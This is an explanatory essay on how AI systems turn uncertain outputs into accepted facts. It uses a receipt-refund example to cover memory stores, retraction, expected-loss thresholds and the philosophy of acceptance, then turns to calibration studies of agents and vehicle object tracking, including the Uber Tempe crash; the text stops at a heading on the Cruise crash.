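# When an AI system should treat uncertain model outputs as accepted fact

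## How a model's output becomes a fact the system relies on

An AI system accepts a proposition when it treats it as true in reasoning and action even though its probability is below one. For example, a program that reads a date from a blurred photograph produces an estimate. Once another program copies that date into a database and calculates with it, the estimate is being used as a fact. Promotion is the step that turns an estimate into an accepted fact, and retraction is the withdrawal of that fact when reasons to doubt it turn up. An accepted fact may still be false. Shapiro (1998) pointed out in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* that no system that reasons from stored statements can guarantee that any of them is true.

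In one example, a customer asks a shop for a refund on 12 June and attaches a photograph of her receipt. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A vision model reads the purchase date as 17 May with probability 0.92 and as 11 May with probability 0.08. The purchase is within the refund period if it was made on 17 May, 26 days earlier, but not if it was made on 11 May, 32 days earlier. Another model compares the receipt with the customer's account and reports a match with probability 0.95.

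### From photograph to payment

These estimates are the output. At promotion, the system picks the likelier date and treats it as the date from then on. At storage, it writes "bought 17 May" to its memory store, the external record it uses across steps and sessions. At derivation, it concludes "eligible" from that entry and the 30-day rule, then copies the purchase date and the conclusion into a summary for the customer's file. The next stage is action, in which the shop pays.

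The last step, retraction, happens only if something turns out to be wrong. Suppose the shop finds its own till record, dated 11 May. The system then has to withdraw the date of 17 May, the eligibility decision and a sentence in the summary, but the money has already been paid out. The system could also retract 17 May without replacing it, for instance if an employee judges the photograph too blurred to read.

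The output held two dates with a probability for each, but promotion keeps only one date and drops the 0.92. This is easy to do by accident in ordinary software. Microsoft's commercial receipt reader returns the transaction date as a single value in year-month-day form. The company's document service also reports confidence scores for many fields, but a program that copies a value without its score produces no error message.

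Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe the same loss in the memories of language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. For an attribute such as the purchase date, a full record would give a probability b(h) to every candidate value h. Most existing memory systems, they argue, in effect store only the most probable candidate:

ĥ = argmax b(h)

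For the receipt, b(17 May) = 0.92 and b(11 May) = 0.08, so the system stores 17 May and discards the probabilities. A later step can't recover them from the store. It would need new evidence, and an agent that already relies on the stored date has little reason to look for any.

Keeping only the confidence score with the date would not fix this. An entry that read "bought 17 May, confidence 0.92" would still omit the 8 percent chance that the date was 11 May, which would put the purchase outside the 30-day limit. If the other possible date had been 18 May, the uncertainty would not have affected the claim.

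The system discards the matching model's 0.95 in the same way. The payment is correct only if the date and the match are both right. If the two models err independently, the probability of that is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.874. However their errors are related, the probability is between 0.87 and 0.92. The system never calculates it, although it is the most relevant figure for deciding whether to pay.

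When a memory is stored as sentences, phrases like "I think" express uncertainty in place of a number, and they can also be lost. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, examined mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to condense conversations into stored facts. Some test sessions included a passing remark that a colleague had become an administrator, but no mention that the colleague later lost that role. Both products stored the promotion as a plain statement without marking that it might be out of date, and an agent that controlled access then relied on it. A comparison store that saved each turn of conversation word for word preserved tentative phrasing. Kwon wrote the sessions by hand, with only four per condition, so the experiment shows how this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

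### What a confidence of 0.92 means

Confidence is the number a model attaches to its own output. Calibration is how closely that number matches the share of outputs that are correct. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for its document service, explains that a confidence of 0.95 means the reading is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. If the refund system's vision model is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 dates it reads at 0.92 are right, but calibration doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

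The receipt example assumes a calibrated 0.92, but the confidence scores of real document readers are often less reliable. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two fairly small vision-language models that extracted fields from invoices and advertising order forms and stated a confidence for each field. The study measured how well confidence separated correct readings from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Confidence signals from the models themselves scored between 0.54 and 0.74. One of those signals was agreement across five repeated readings, which can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

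AUROC measures discrimination, and a model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A model that states 0.6 confidence for every field and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding its errors. A refund system needs both confidence scores that match how often the model is right and lower scores for doubtful receipts than for clear ones.

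In one error that Jin and colleagues reproduce, which could easily happen with a receipt, a model mistook the time stamp of a printout for the document's issue date and stated a confidence of 0.943. The researchers' own score, which combined the legibility of the image, the value's position on the page, a set of content rules and another model's reading, gave the same date 0.083. Across their datasets, the combined score raised AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.99, so a designer can get better confidence estimates by using evidence beyond the model's stated confidence. But they write that a calibrated probability "is not yet a decision", so the designer still has to decide when to accept a value.

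### Believing to a degree and accepting

Philosophers developed the distinction between belief and acceptance while thinking about people. Belief comes in degrees and follows the evidence, mostly without choice, while acceptance is an all-or-nothing choice. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, quotes L. Jonathan Cohen's 1989 definition, in which accepting a proposition means following "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it and reasoning from it as a premise. Her example is a lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that her client is guilty. The lawyer accepts that the client is innocent and reasons from that premise in court, but not at brunch with friends.

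In these terms, the 0.92 is a degree of belief and "bought 17 May" is something the system accepts. Whoever designed the promotion step chose to have the system accept it.

Acceptance and probability also behave differently in deduction. Someone who accepts several premises is committed to whatever follows from them together, as firmly as to the premises themselves. But probability falls as uncertain premises are combined. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.60. A system that has accepted all ten will still state the conclusion with as little qualification as any one of them.

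The lawyer can accept her client's innocence during the trial without losing her belief in his guilt, and she can return to that belief afterwards. The refund system makes the mistake of discarding its confidence in a date when it promotes the date to accepted fact. It could have accepted the date and still kept a record of that confidence to return to.

A stored output also loses the context in which the system accepted it. Bratman (1992) argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that it can be reasonable to accept a proposition in one setting and not in another where it is equally relevant. The shop may reasonably accept 17 May when deciding whether to refund a cheap kettle. Six months later, an investigator who suspects refund fraud may open the same entry, and the six days between the two readings could matter a great deal to her. The entry doesn't record that the system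 accepted the date for a small refund.

### Why a system accepts at all

Carrying probabilities along without ever accepting an output as fact becomes difficult where one program hands over to another. The 30-day rule takes a date and returns yes or no. A date column in a database holds one date. A tool call, which is an agent's request for another program to do something, needs a definite amount and account number. The final decision, whether the shop pays, is also yes or no.

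The storage and computation needed to keep several candidate values are a further reason to accept just one, and this reason matters more at larger scales. It matters little for this one receipt, because the system could easily keep two dates and their probabilities until the payment. But a file with 20 uncertain fields and two readings of each has 2²⁰ possible combinations, just over a million. Storing a separate probability for each field avoids most of that if the fields are independent, but derived conclusions usually depend on several fields at once. Liao and colleagues, who favor keeping probabilities in memory, concede that a complete distribution is impractical because the list of candidate values may have no fixed end and updating every candidate after each observation takes too much computation.

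Soter notes that people, too, could not get through a day if they consciously considered every belief they rely on. So a system that acts has to accept some claims as fact, and how probable a claim must be before the system accepts it depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be.

### What the store can keep beside the fact

A system can accept the date on the receipt as fact and still store other information with it, such as its provenance, the record of where it came from. This might include the photograph, the vision model and the day the model read the receipt, 12 June. Provenance differs from confidence because a complete provenance record may not include the probability that the date is correct, and that probability doesn't identify which photograph to check.

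*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), a study of six language models, compares stores with and without such records. In the plain store, entries carry no source, and an entry the agent has merged from older ones looks like a new note. In the labeled version, anything the model writes after reading an outside document counts as untrusted and carries the document's identifier. A merged entry keeps all its sources and takes the lowest trust level among its parts, so a customer summary that mixed the shop's own records with a reading of the customer's photograph would count as untrusted.

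The record should also cover timing. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that a memory item show when the system created or updated it, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence is still valid and whether later observations have replaced it. Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built a similar memory layer in *LEDGER*. A language model proposes facts, explicit rules decide which value is current, and each fact keeps its source and the period in which it held. The refund case needs such a period because "eligible" stops being true after 16 June, even though the 17 May purchase date, if correct, stays correct.

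*Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026), a paper on medical records, distinguishes between a patient's true state, the observations clinicians happen to make, the evidence a system takes in, and the belief it forms. It traces the errors it discusses to confusion between neighboring stages. Pissarra and Souza work for a company that builds record systems of this kind, and their paper reports no experiments, but the distinction is still useful for the receipt. The day of the sale, the photograph, the model's reading, and the 92 percent belief are four different things, and the entry "bought 17 May" stands in for all of them.

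### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

A good record helps with retraction only if the system's reasoning allows conclusions to be withdrawn. Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, doesn't allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add conclusions but never remove one. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), if a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′ for any added premises Σ′.

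In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. This suits mathematics, where a theorem stays proved, but it works badly for the refund. The system concludes "eligible" from "bought 17 May", today's date and the 30-day rule. If it then adds "bought 11 May" from the till record, "not eligible" also follows, because the earlier date is outside the 30 days. "Eligible" still follows too, because its premises are still there. Classical logic allows any statement to follow from this contradiction, including ones unrelated to the refund.

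In non-monotonic reasoning, new premises can invalidate a conclusion. In the standard example, a reasoner concludes that a bird called Tweety flies because birds usually fly, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Shapiro describes rules that work this way by depending on what is absent from the store as well as what is present. The refund system could have a rule that takes 17 May as the purchase date if the vision model read that date and the store holds no better evidence of a different one. When the till record arrives with a different date, the second condition fails. The 17 May date then loses its support, and so does "eligible", which depends on it.

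The original premises are all still true, including that on 12 June the vision model read the date as 17 May with probability 0.92. *Non-monotonic inference* (2005), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics*, gives a definition that covers this case, in which new information overturns a conclusion without making the premises false. The system should therefore store the report of the reading and the accepted date as separate statements. The report never needs correcting, and the system can return to it after withdrawing the date.

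Work on such reasoning took shape in the late 1970s. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 recorded the reasons for each belief and used them to update the current set of beliefs. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave a general theory of how to remove a proposition from a set of beliefs or revise the set to include a new one. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), de Kleer labeled every statement with the assumptions it depended on, so that a program could work with incompatible alternatives at the same time. According to Shapiro, the logicians and the builders of truth maintenance systems rarely cited each other.

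Work in both traditions mostly assumed that statements were held in one explicit collection. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may now be spread over stored memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters. Even the small refund system has this problem. It stores the date in a database field, where a program can find and change it, but "eligible" also appears in the text of a customer summary that no longer mentions the photograph.

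## How high the threshold for acceptance should be

The refund system can make two mistakes with the date on the receipt. It can accept 17 May and pay a customer who bought too early to qualify, or it can decline to accept 17 May and refuse a customer who bought in time. Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop 200, including the refund and the work of trying to get it back, and a wrong refusal costs 20, mostly for handling the complaint. Suppose also, for now, that the match with the customer's account is certain, so only the date is in doubt.

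### The threshold from expected loss

Let p be the probability that the date is right, L_wrong the loss from accepting a false date and L_miss the loss from failing to accept a true one. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability. Accepting the date has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_wrong, and not accepting it has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Accepting is at least as good when

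(1 − p) × L_wrong ≤ p × L_miss

which rearranges to

p ≥ L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

For the refund, the threshold is 200/220, or 0.909, and the reading of 0.92 is just above it. Paying has an expected loss of 0.08 × 200 = 16, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.92 × 20 = 18.4. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, but a small error in that ratio can change the decision. If a wrong refusal cost 15 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.930 and the system should refuse.

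When a decision is this close, it is often worth finding out more. Suppose an employee can establish the date by looking up the shop's till record, at a cost of 3. That is far less than the expected loss of 16 from paying or 18.4 from refusing. The system should pay without checking only from p = 0.985, where the expected loss from paying falls to 3, and refuse without checking only up to p = 0.15, where the expected loss from refusing reaches 3. It should send everything in between to the employee. In the example so far, the system paid at p = 0.92 without checking, and the till record turned up afterwards.

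A check is worth most at the threshold, where paying and refusing both lose about 18.2, so a check that cost more than that would never be worthwhile. An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. If the employee got the date wrong one time in 50, checking at p = 0.92 would lose only about 3.7.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues cite a 1970 rule by C. K. Chow, under which the best policy for a single-step decision is a threshold on a calibrated risk score. They argue that an agent acting over many steps needs more than such a threshold, because two runs with the same risk of failure can differ in how easily the agent could recover. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but it can't take back an email to the wrong person. The paper therefore compares the expected utility of intervening with that of carrying on. If the refund system is about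 to pay, the check has an advantage of 16 − 3 = 13.

### One date, several purposes

The threshold depends on how the date will be used, so the same reading can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. The losses in this table are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

| Use of the date 17 May | Loss if accepted and wrong | Loss if right but not accepted | Threshold | Is 0.92 enough? |
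|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a warranty reminder | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Paying the refund, with no check available | 200 | 20 | 0.909 | Yes, narrowly |
| Closing a fraud inquiry | 2,000 | 20 | 0.990 | No |

A single cut-off for everything a system writes to memory would be too strict for the reminder or too lax for the inquiry. If the system stores the 0.92 with the date, the reminder program and the investigator can each apply their own threshold.

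### What goes wrong when accepted facts combine

The simplest threshold view, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis after John Locke, is that a person should believe a proposition exactly when its probability is high enough. The best-known objection is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 11 tickets and one winner, each ticket loses with probability 10/11. This is exactly the refund threshold, so a system with that threshold accepts that each ticket will lose. It also accepts that one ticket will win. These 12 statements can't all be true. The same contradiction arises at any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough (67 tickets for a threshold of 0.985).

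A shop could face the same problem if its bank warned that exactly one of 100 receipts, each for a refund like this one, was forged. Each receipt would be genuine with probability 0.99, which is above the threshold of 0.985, so the system would pay all 100 refunds unchecked and be certain to lose 200. An employee who checked the receipts one by one until the forgery turned up would need about 50 checks on average, at a cost of about 150. Skipping the check looks right for each receipt taken alone but is wrong for the batch, because every receipt that proves genuine makes the remaining ones more likely to be forged.

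The lottery paradox depends on knowing that one of the accepted statements is false. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) showed that ordinary experience of error is enough to create a similar problem. An author believes every statement in her new book. Readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and writes in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief is reasonable, but together they are inconsistent. Makinson tentatively concluded that a set of beliefs can be irrational even when each belief in it is rational. He admitted the unwelcome result that the author would have to change some of her beliefs to make the set rational, and he did not say which ones.

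A customer's file resembles such a book. If it holds 20 independent facts, each with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With 47 such facts, the probability of at least one error exceeds 0.909. A system with a threshold of 0.909 would accept every fact in that file and also accept that at least one of them is false. If a decision rests on 20 independent facts, each would need a probability of about 0.995 for the probability that all are true to reach 0.909.

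Accepting facts separately can lead to the wrong decision even when there are only two, as with the refund. With the account match uncertain again, the date has a probability of 0.92 and the match 0.95. Each exceeds the 0.909 threshold, but the probability that both are correct is only 0.874 if the errors are independent. The expected loss is then 25.2 from paying and 17.5 from refusing. A system that accepts both facts and reasons from them will pay, although even an outright refusal would be better.

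The two models' errors may be related, since a blurred photograph could mislead both. For two claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂ whose correctness has correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation would have to be about 0.6 to lift the refund to 0.909. That correlation can't be determined from separate confidence scores, however well calibrated they are. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives a 1/4 chance that both succeed. But if both steps need heads, they succeed together half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, they never both succeed.

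### Replies to the paradoxes

Richard Foley defended the threshold view by giving up the principle that anyone who accepts A and accepts B must also accept "A and B". He held that a person can rationally believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, followed Foley and used versions of both paradoxes to work out how belief and degrees of confidence fit together. Under Foley's view, the refund system may accept the date and the match separately, but it must calculate a probability for the refund itself and test that. At 0.874, the refund fails the test. This result agrees with the expected-loss rule, but the system is awkward to build because a program can no longer freely derive new facts from accepted ones. For example, the rule that derives "eligible" from a stored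 date has no probability to work with.

Bratman and Cohen tie acceptance to what a person is doing. On Bratman's view, the shop can use 17 May for a reminder but not for a fraud inquiry. This view helps less within a single context, where the date and the match enter the same calculation. On Cohen's definition, a shop that accepts both as premises is committed to the refund. The shop could decline to accept one of them for this purpose, but neither account gives a way to choose which.

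Isaac Levi treated acceptance as a decision with its own aims, to gain information and avoid error. In his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*, an inquirer lists n possible answers to a question and, in the simplest case, rejects every answer whose probability is below q/n, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bold she is. She then accepts that the truth is among the remaining answers. If she asks which of 11 tickets will win, each has probability 1/11, which is never below q/11, so she rejects none of them and no contradiction arises.

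For the receipt, with two possible dates, Levi's rule rejects 11 May if its probability, 0.08, is below q/2, so anyone with q above 0.16 accepts 17 May. If the designer instead asks which day in May the purchase took place, there are 31 possible answers. Even the boldest inquirer can then reject only dates with a probability below 1/31, about 0.032, so 11 May can't be rejected. What the system accepts would therefore depend on how the designer framed the question. The rule also leaves out the 200 and the 20, so the shop would still need the expected-loss calculation before paying.

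In reply, Hannes Leitgeb keeps a threshold and lets accepted facts combine freely, but he requires more than high probability. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines a proposition X as stable at level r if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. X must therefore stay probable whatever one learns, unless what one learns rules X out. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails even at r = 1/2, because its probability drops to exactly 1/2 if one learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

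With independent errors, the refund has four possible cases:

| | Right account | Wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Bought 17 May | 0.874 | 0.046 |
| Bought 11 May | 0.076 | 0.004 |

At r = 1/2, "bought 17 May, right account" is stable, and the system can accept it and everything that follows from it without contradiction. But its probability is 0.874, which is too low for the losses at stake. If the designer raises r to 0.909 to match those losses, the strongest stable proposition is that at least one of the two facts is right. That proposition has a probability of 0.996, but it doesn't help the system decide whether to give a refund.

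Hans Rott made a general objection of this kind in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, arguing that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. According to Douven and Rott, a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly is much better at producing informative beliefs. Lin and Kelly's rule discards any possibility that is far less likely than the most likely one. With "far less" set at ten to one, it would discard three of the four cases and accept the date and the match together. That result is informative, but a shop that relied on it would again be paying when the probability that both are correct is 0.874.

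A strictly Bayesian system would accept no uncertain claim as fact. It would keep all its probabilities, calculate the expected loss of each action and take the one with the lowest. This is hard to fault for a single decision, and the calculation that favored checking the till never required the system to accept the date. But, as described earlier, databases, rules and payment programs need definite values, and full distributions grow quickly. Some agents follow this approach only in part, such as the one in *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which attaches one of seven certainty labels to each claim.

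The refund system can use ideas from both Foley and the Bayesians. It can accept 17 May for the current payment, store the 0.92 probability with it, and calculate a new probability whenever a conclusion depends on more than one uncertain fact.

### When the stated probability is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the stated probability is correct. Suppose the vision model gives its readings of some receipts a probability of 0.92, but only 80 percent of those readings are right. If the match is again taken as certain, the expected loss is 40 for paying and 16 for refusing, so a system that can only pay or refuse will make the worse choice and pay. A system that can also check avoids this mistake, because checking is still the best option at 0.80.

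Errors are more dangerous above 0.985, where the system stops checking. At a stated confidence of 0.99, the expected loss from paying is 2. If such readings are right only 90 percent of the time, the actual average loss is 20, nearly seven times the price of the skipped check. Because no one looks at those receipts, the shop is unlikely to notice.

The shop can fix this by checking a random sample of the receipts that the system would otherwise pay unchecked. To be 95 percent confident that the system reads at least 98.5 percent of them correctly, the shop would need to check about 200 and find no errors, at a cost of 600.

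### Agents that judge their own work

Confidence in the reading of one date concerns a fairly simple matter. An agent that reads the receipt, matches the account and prepares the payment could instead report how likely the whole task is to have succeeded, but recent experiments give good reason not to use that figure in the formula without adjustment.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three models that were current at the start of the year. A separate agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks; 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22 percent; and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27 percent. Telling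 the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered the estimates about equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so the failures were no easier to find.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both how well models estimate their chance of success and how they act on those estimates. Each model decided whether to accept a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, which makes the threshold 0.5. The tasks were chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Given their own estimates, the models chose roughly as expected-utility theory recommends, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts they couldn't fulfil. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, earned more after seeing their own failures,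 mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, not because they got much better at picking the right ones.

The size of the error can also change during a run. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. On questions that required several searches, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were about 25 percentage points too high at early steps and 61 points too high at late ones, though the late figure comes from only 13 estimates. In a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Part of this change is probably because successful runs finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are failing.

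Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence move the other way. In estimates made partway through the programming tasks, it usually fell as the work went on, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and these estimates came from an agent observing the work. In both cases, a correction worked out at one stage of a run could be badly wrong at another. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, for which a correction fitted to all steps at once cut the average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

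Even well-calibrated confidence estimates are of little use for deciding what to check if they are much the same for good and bad runs. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that on simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.575 for GPT-4.1 and 0.523 for Kimi-K2.5, where 0.5 is chance. With scores like these, no threshold would separate the refunds that need a check from those that don't.

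Researchers have begun to develop better confidence estimates. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes estimating confidence from the record of the whole run, whereas most methods use only the final action. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent by rewarding it at each step when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. Its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in task success. The trained agent could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. A refund agent trained this way might learn to send faded receipts to an employee but still fail to notice its own mistake on a clear one.

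## How vehicles and cameras confirm and drop what they detect

Unlike the refund system, which has one photograph of the receipt, a car's camera takes a new picture of the street ten or more times a second. Its software can therefore wait to see whether a detection comes back before accepting that something is there. Engineers who built object trackers, first for radar and later for cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), worked out rules for how long to wait and when to drop an object.

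A detection is one report from one frame, such as "person, 30 meters ahead". A track is the software's running record of one object, including its past positions and estimated speed and direction. When a detection fits no existing track, the software starts a tentative one. It then predicts where the object should be in the next frame and looks for a detection near that point. After enough matches, it promotes the track to confirmed, and the car plans its route around the object. If there are enough misses, the software retracts the track by deleting it.

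### Three detections out of four

The simplest rule confirms a track after detections in at least M of N frames. If each frame gives a detection with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of confirmation is

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to k = N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of N. For three out of four, this becomes

P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

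Suppose glare on a wet road causes a false detection at one spot in a tenth of all frames (p = 0.1). The rule then confirms a false object with probability 0.0036 + 0.0001 = 0.0037. If the detector detects a real pedestrian in nine frames out of ten, the rule confirms the pedestrian with probability 0.2916 + 0.6561 ≈ 0.948. A tracker that confirmed objects from a single frame would confirm the false object 27 times as often and would also miss more pedestrians.

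Changing M makes one of the two errors rarer and the other more common:

| Rule | False object confirmed | Real object confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0037 | 0.948 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0001 | 0.656 |

The right choice depends on how much harm each error would do, as it did for the refund. Waiting can also do harm. At ten frames a second, four frames take 0.4 seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels 8 meters in that time.

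The rule's small error rate applies to one group of four frames, and an hour of video at ten frames a second contains 9,000 such groups, so a spot with glare this frequent would produce about 33 false objects an hour. The 0.948 figure is the probability that the tracker confirms a real object, not the probability that a confirmed object is real. If only one in 1,000 of the spots the tracker examines holds a real object, about 80 percent of its confirmed tracks will be false.

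Deletion rules work in a similar way. A tracker might drop an object after three misses in a row. For the pedestrian, the probability of that happening in any given three frames would be 0.001. But if she walks behind a parked van for a second, the camera will miss her for ten frames in a row. Many trackers therefore keep a confirmed track for a while after detections stop and move it along its predicted path. If they keep it too long, the car brakes for someone who is no longer there.

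### A running score

The main alternative to counting frames is a score based on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s. After each frame, the tracker adds

ln [ P(frame | real object) / P(frame | false object) ]

With the same detection rates, each detection adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the object's score, and each miss subtracts 2.2. The tracker confirms the object when the score reaches an upper limit and deletes it when the score reaches a lower limit. Wald's approximate upper limit is ln[(1 − β)/α] and his approximate lower limit is ln[β/(1 − α)], where α is the tolerable probability of confirming a false object and β is the tolerable probability of deleting a real one.

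Setting α and β to the error rates of the three-of-four rule, 0.0037 and 0.052, gives limits of about 5.5 and −3.0. With these limits, the tracker confirms an object once detections outnumber misses by three and deletes it once misses outnumber detections by two. It confirms a false object with probability 0.0014 and a real one with probability 0.988, so both error rates are lower than those of the three-of-four rule. It needs an average of 3.7 frames to decide about a real object and 2.5 for a false one, although it can take much longer when detections and misses are mixed.

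A score can also give more weight to detections that are sharp or close to the predicted position, while the M-of-N rule counts every detection equally.

### When every frame repeats the same mistake

Both methods, as worked out here, assume that errors in different frames are independent. They often aren't, because whatever fooled the detector in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

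Suppose the glare still causes false detections in a tenth of all frames, but they come in runs, with a 0.8 probability that a false detection in one frame is followed by another in the next. The three-of-four rule now confirms a false object with probability 0.078, about 21 times the earlier figure. In the extreme case, the detector is wrong in every frame at a tenth of the spots and never wrong elsewhere. The probability is then 0.1, the same as with a single frame, and extra frames don't reduce it. Extra frames also don't help if the detector misses a person pushing a bicycle in every frame.

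The running score can allow for this if the designer knows how the errors are related. When false detections repeat with probability 0.8, a second detection is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from a real object as from a false one, so it adds about 0.12 to the score instead of 2.2. After the first detection, the tracker would need 29 more in a row to confirm the object. That takes three seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels 60 meters in that time. A second sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar beside a camera, would usually provide better evidence.

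A new photograph of the receipt in better light would likewise help much more than further readings of the blurred one. If we again treat the account match as certain, a reading of 0.92 makes 17 May 11.5 times as likely as 11 May. If a second photograph independently favored 17 May by the same factor, the probability of that date would rise to 0.992, high enough to pay without checking the till.

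Some systems check new readings against what they already believe, which can lead them to reject evidence that a belief is wrong. *Stream-based perception for cognitive agents in mobile ecosystems* (Dötterl, Bruns and colleagues, 2019) describes rules that filter a phone's sensor data before it can become a belief. If the agent believes that its user is cycling, it forwards a GPS reading only when that reading lies within 20 meters of one from the previous two seconds, a limit of 36 km/h. The rule removes many faulty readings. But if the user takes the bicycle onto a train and the agent still believes she is cycling, readings taken a second apart at 100 km/h will be 28 meters apart, and the rule will reject correct ones.

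### Lost history in the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the software's records to establish that it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it had no trouble detecting that something was there.

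The difficulty was predicting where she would go. The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a typical goal for its class. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. Objects of unknown class had no typical goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

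| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
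| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Her successive positions would have shown this however the software classified her, but the software restarted her tracking history each time it changed her class. A record of where the sensors detected an object remains useful evidence even if the software changes its interpretation of what the object is. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when the class changes.

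That change alone might not have been enough. At 3.9 seconds, the software had a little history again and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles there. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. So the wrong class did harm both by supplying a wrong goal and by resetting the history each time it changed.

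The car could still have stopped at that point. It was about 243 feet from the place of impact, and braking within the software's own limits would have taken roughly 140 feet, not counting any delay in the brakes. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within those limits. The software then delayed braking for another second, by design. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began.

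The operator was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The tracking failure explains why the software did not brake in time, but the crash also happened because the operator did not intervene.

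### A wrong impact class in the Cruise crash

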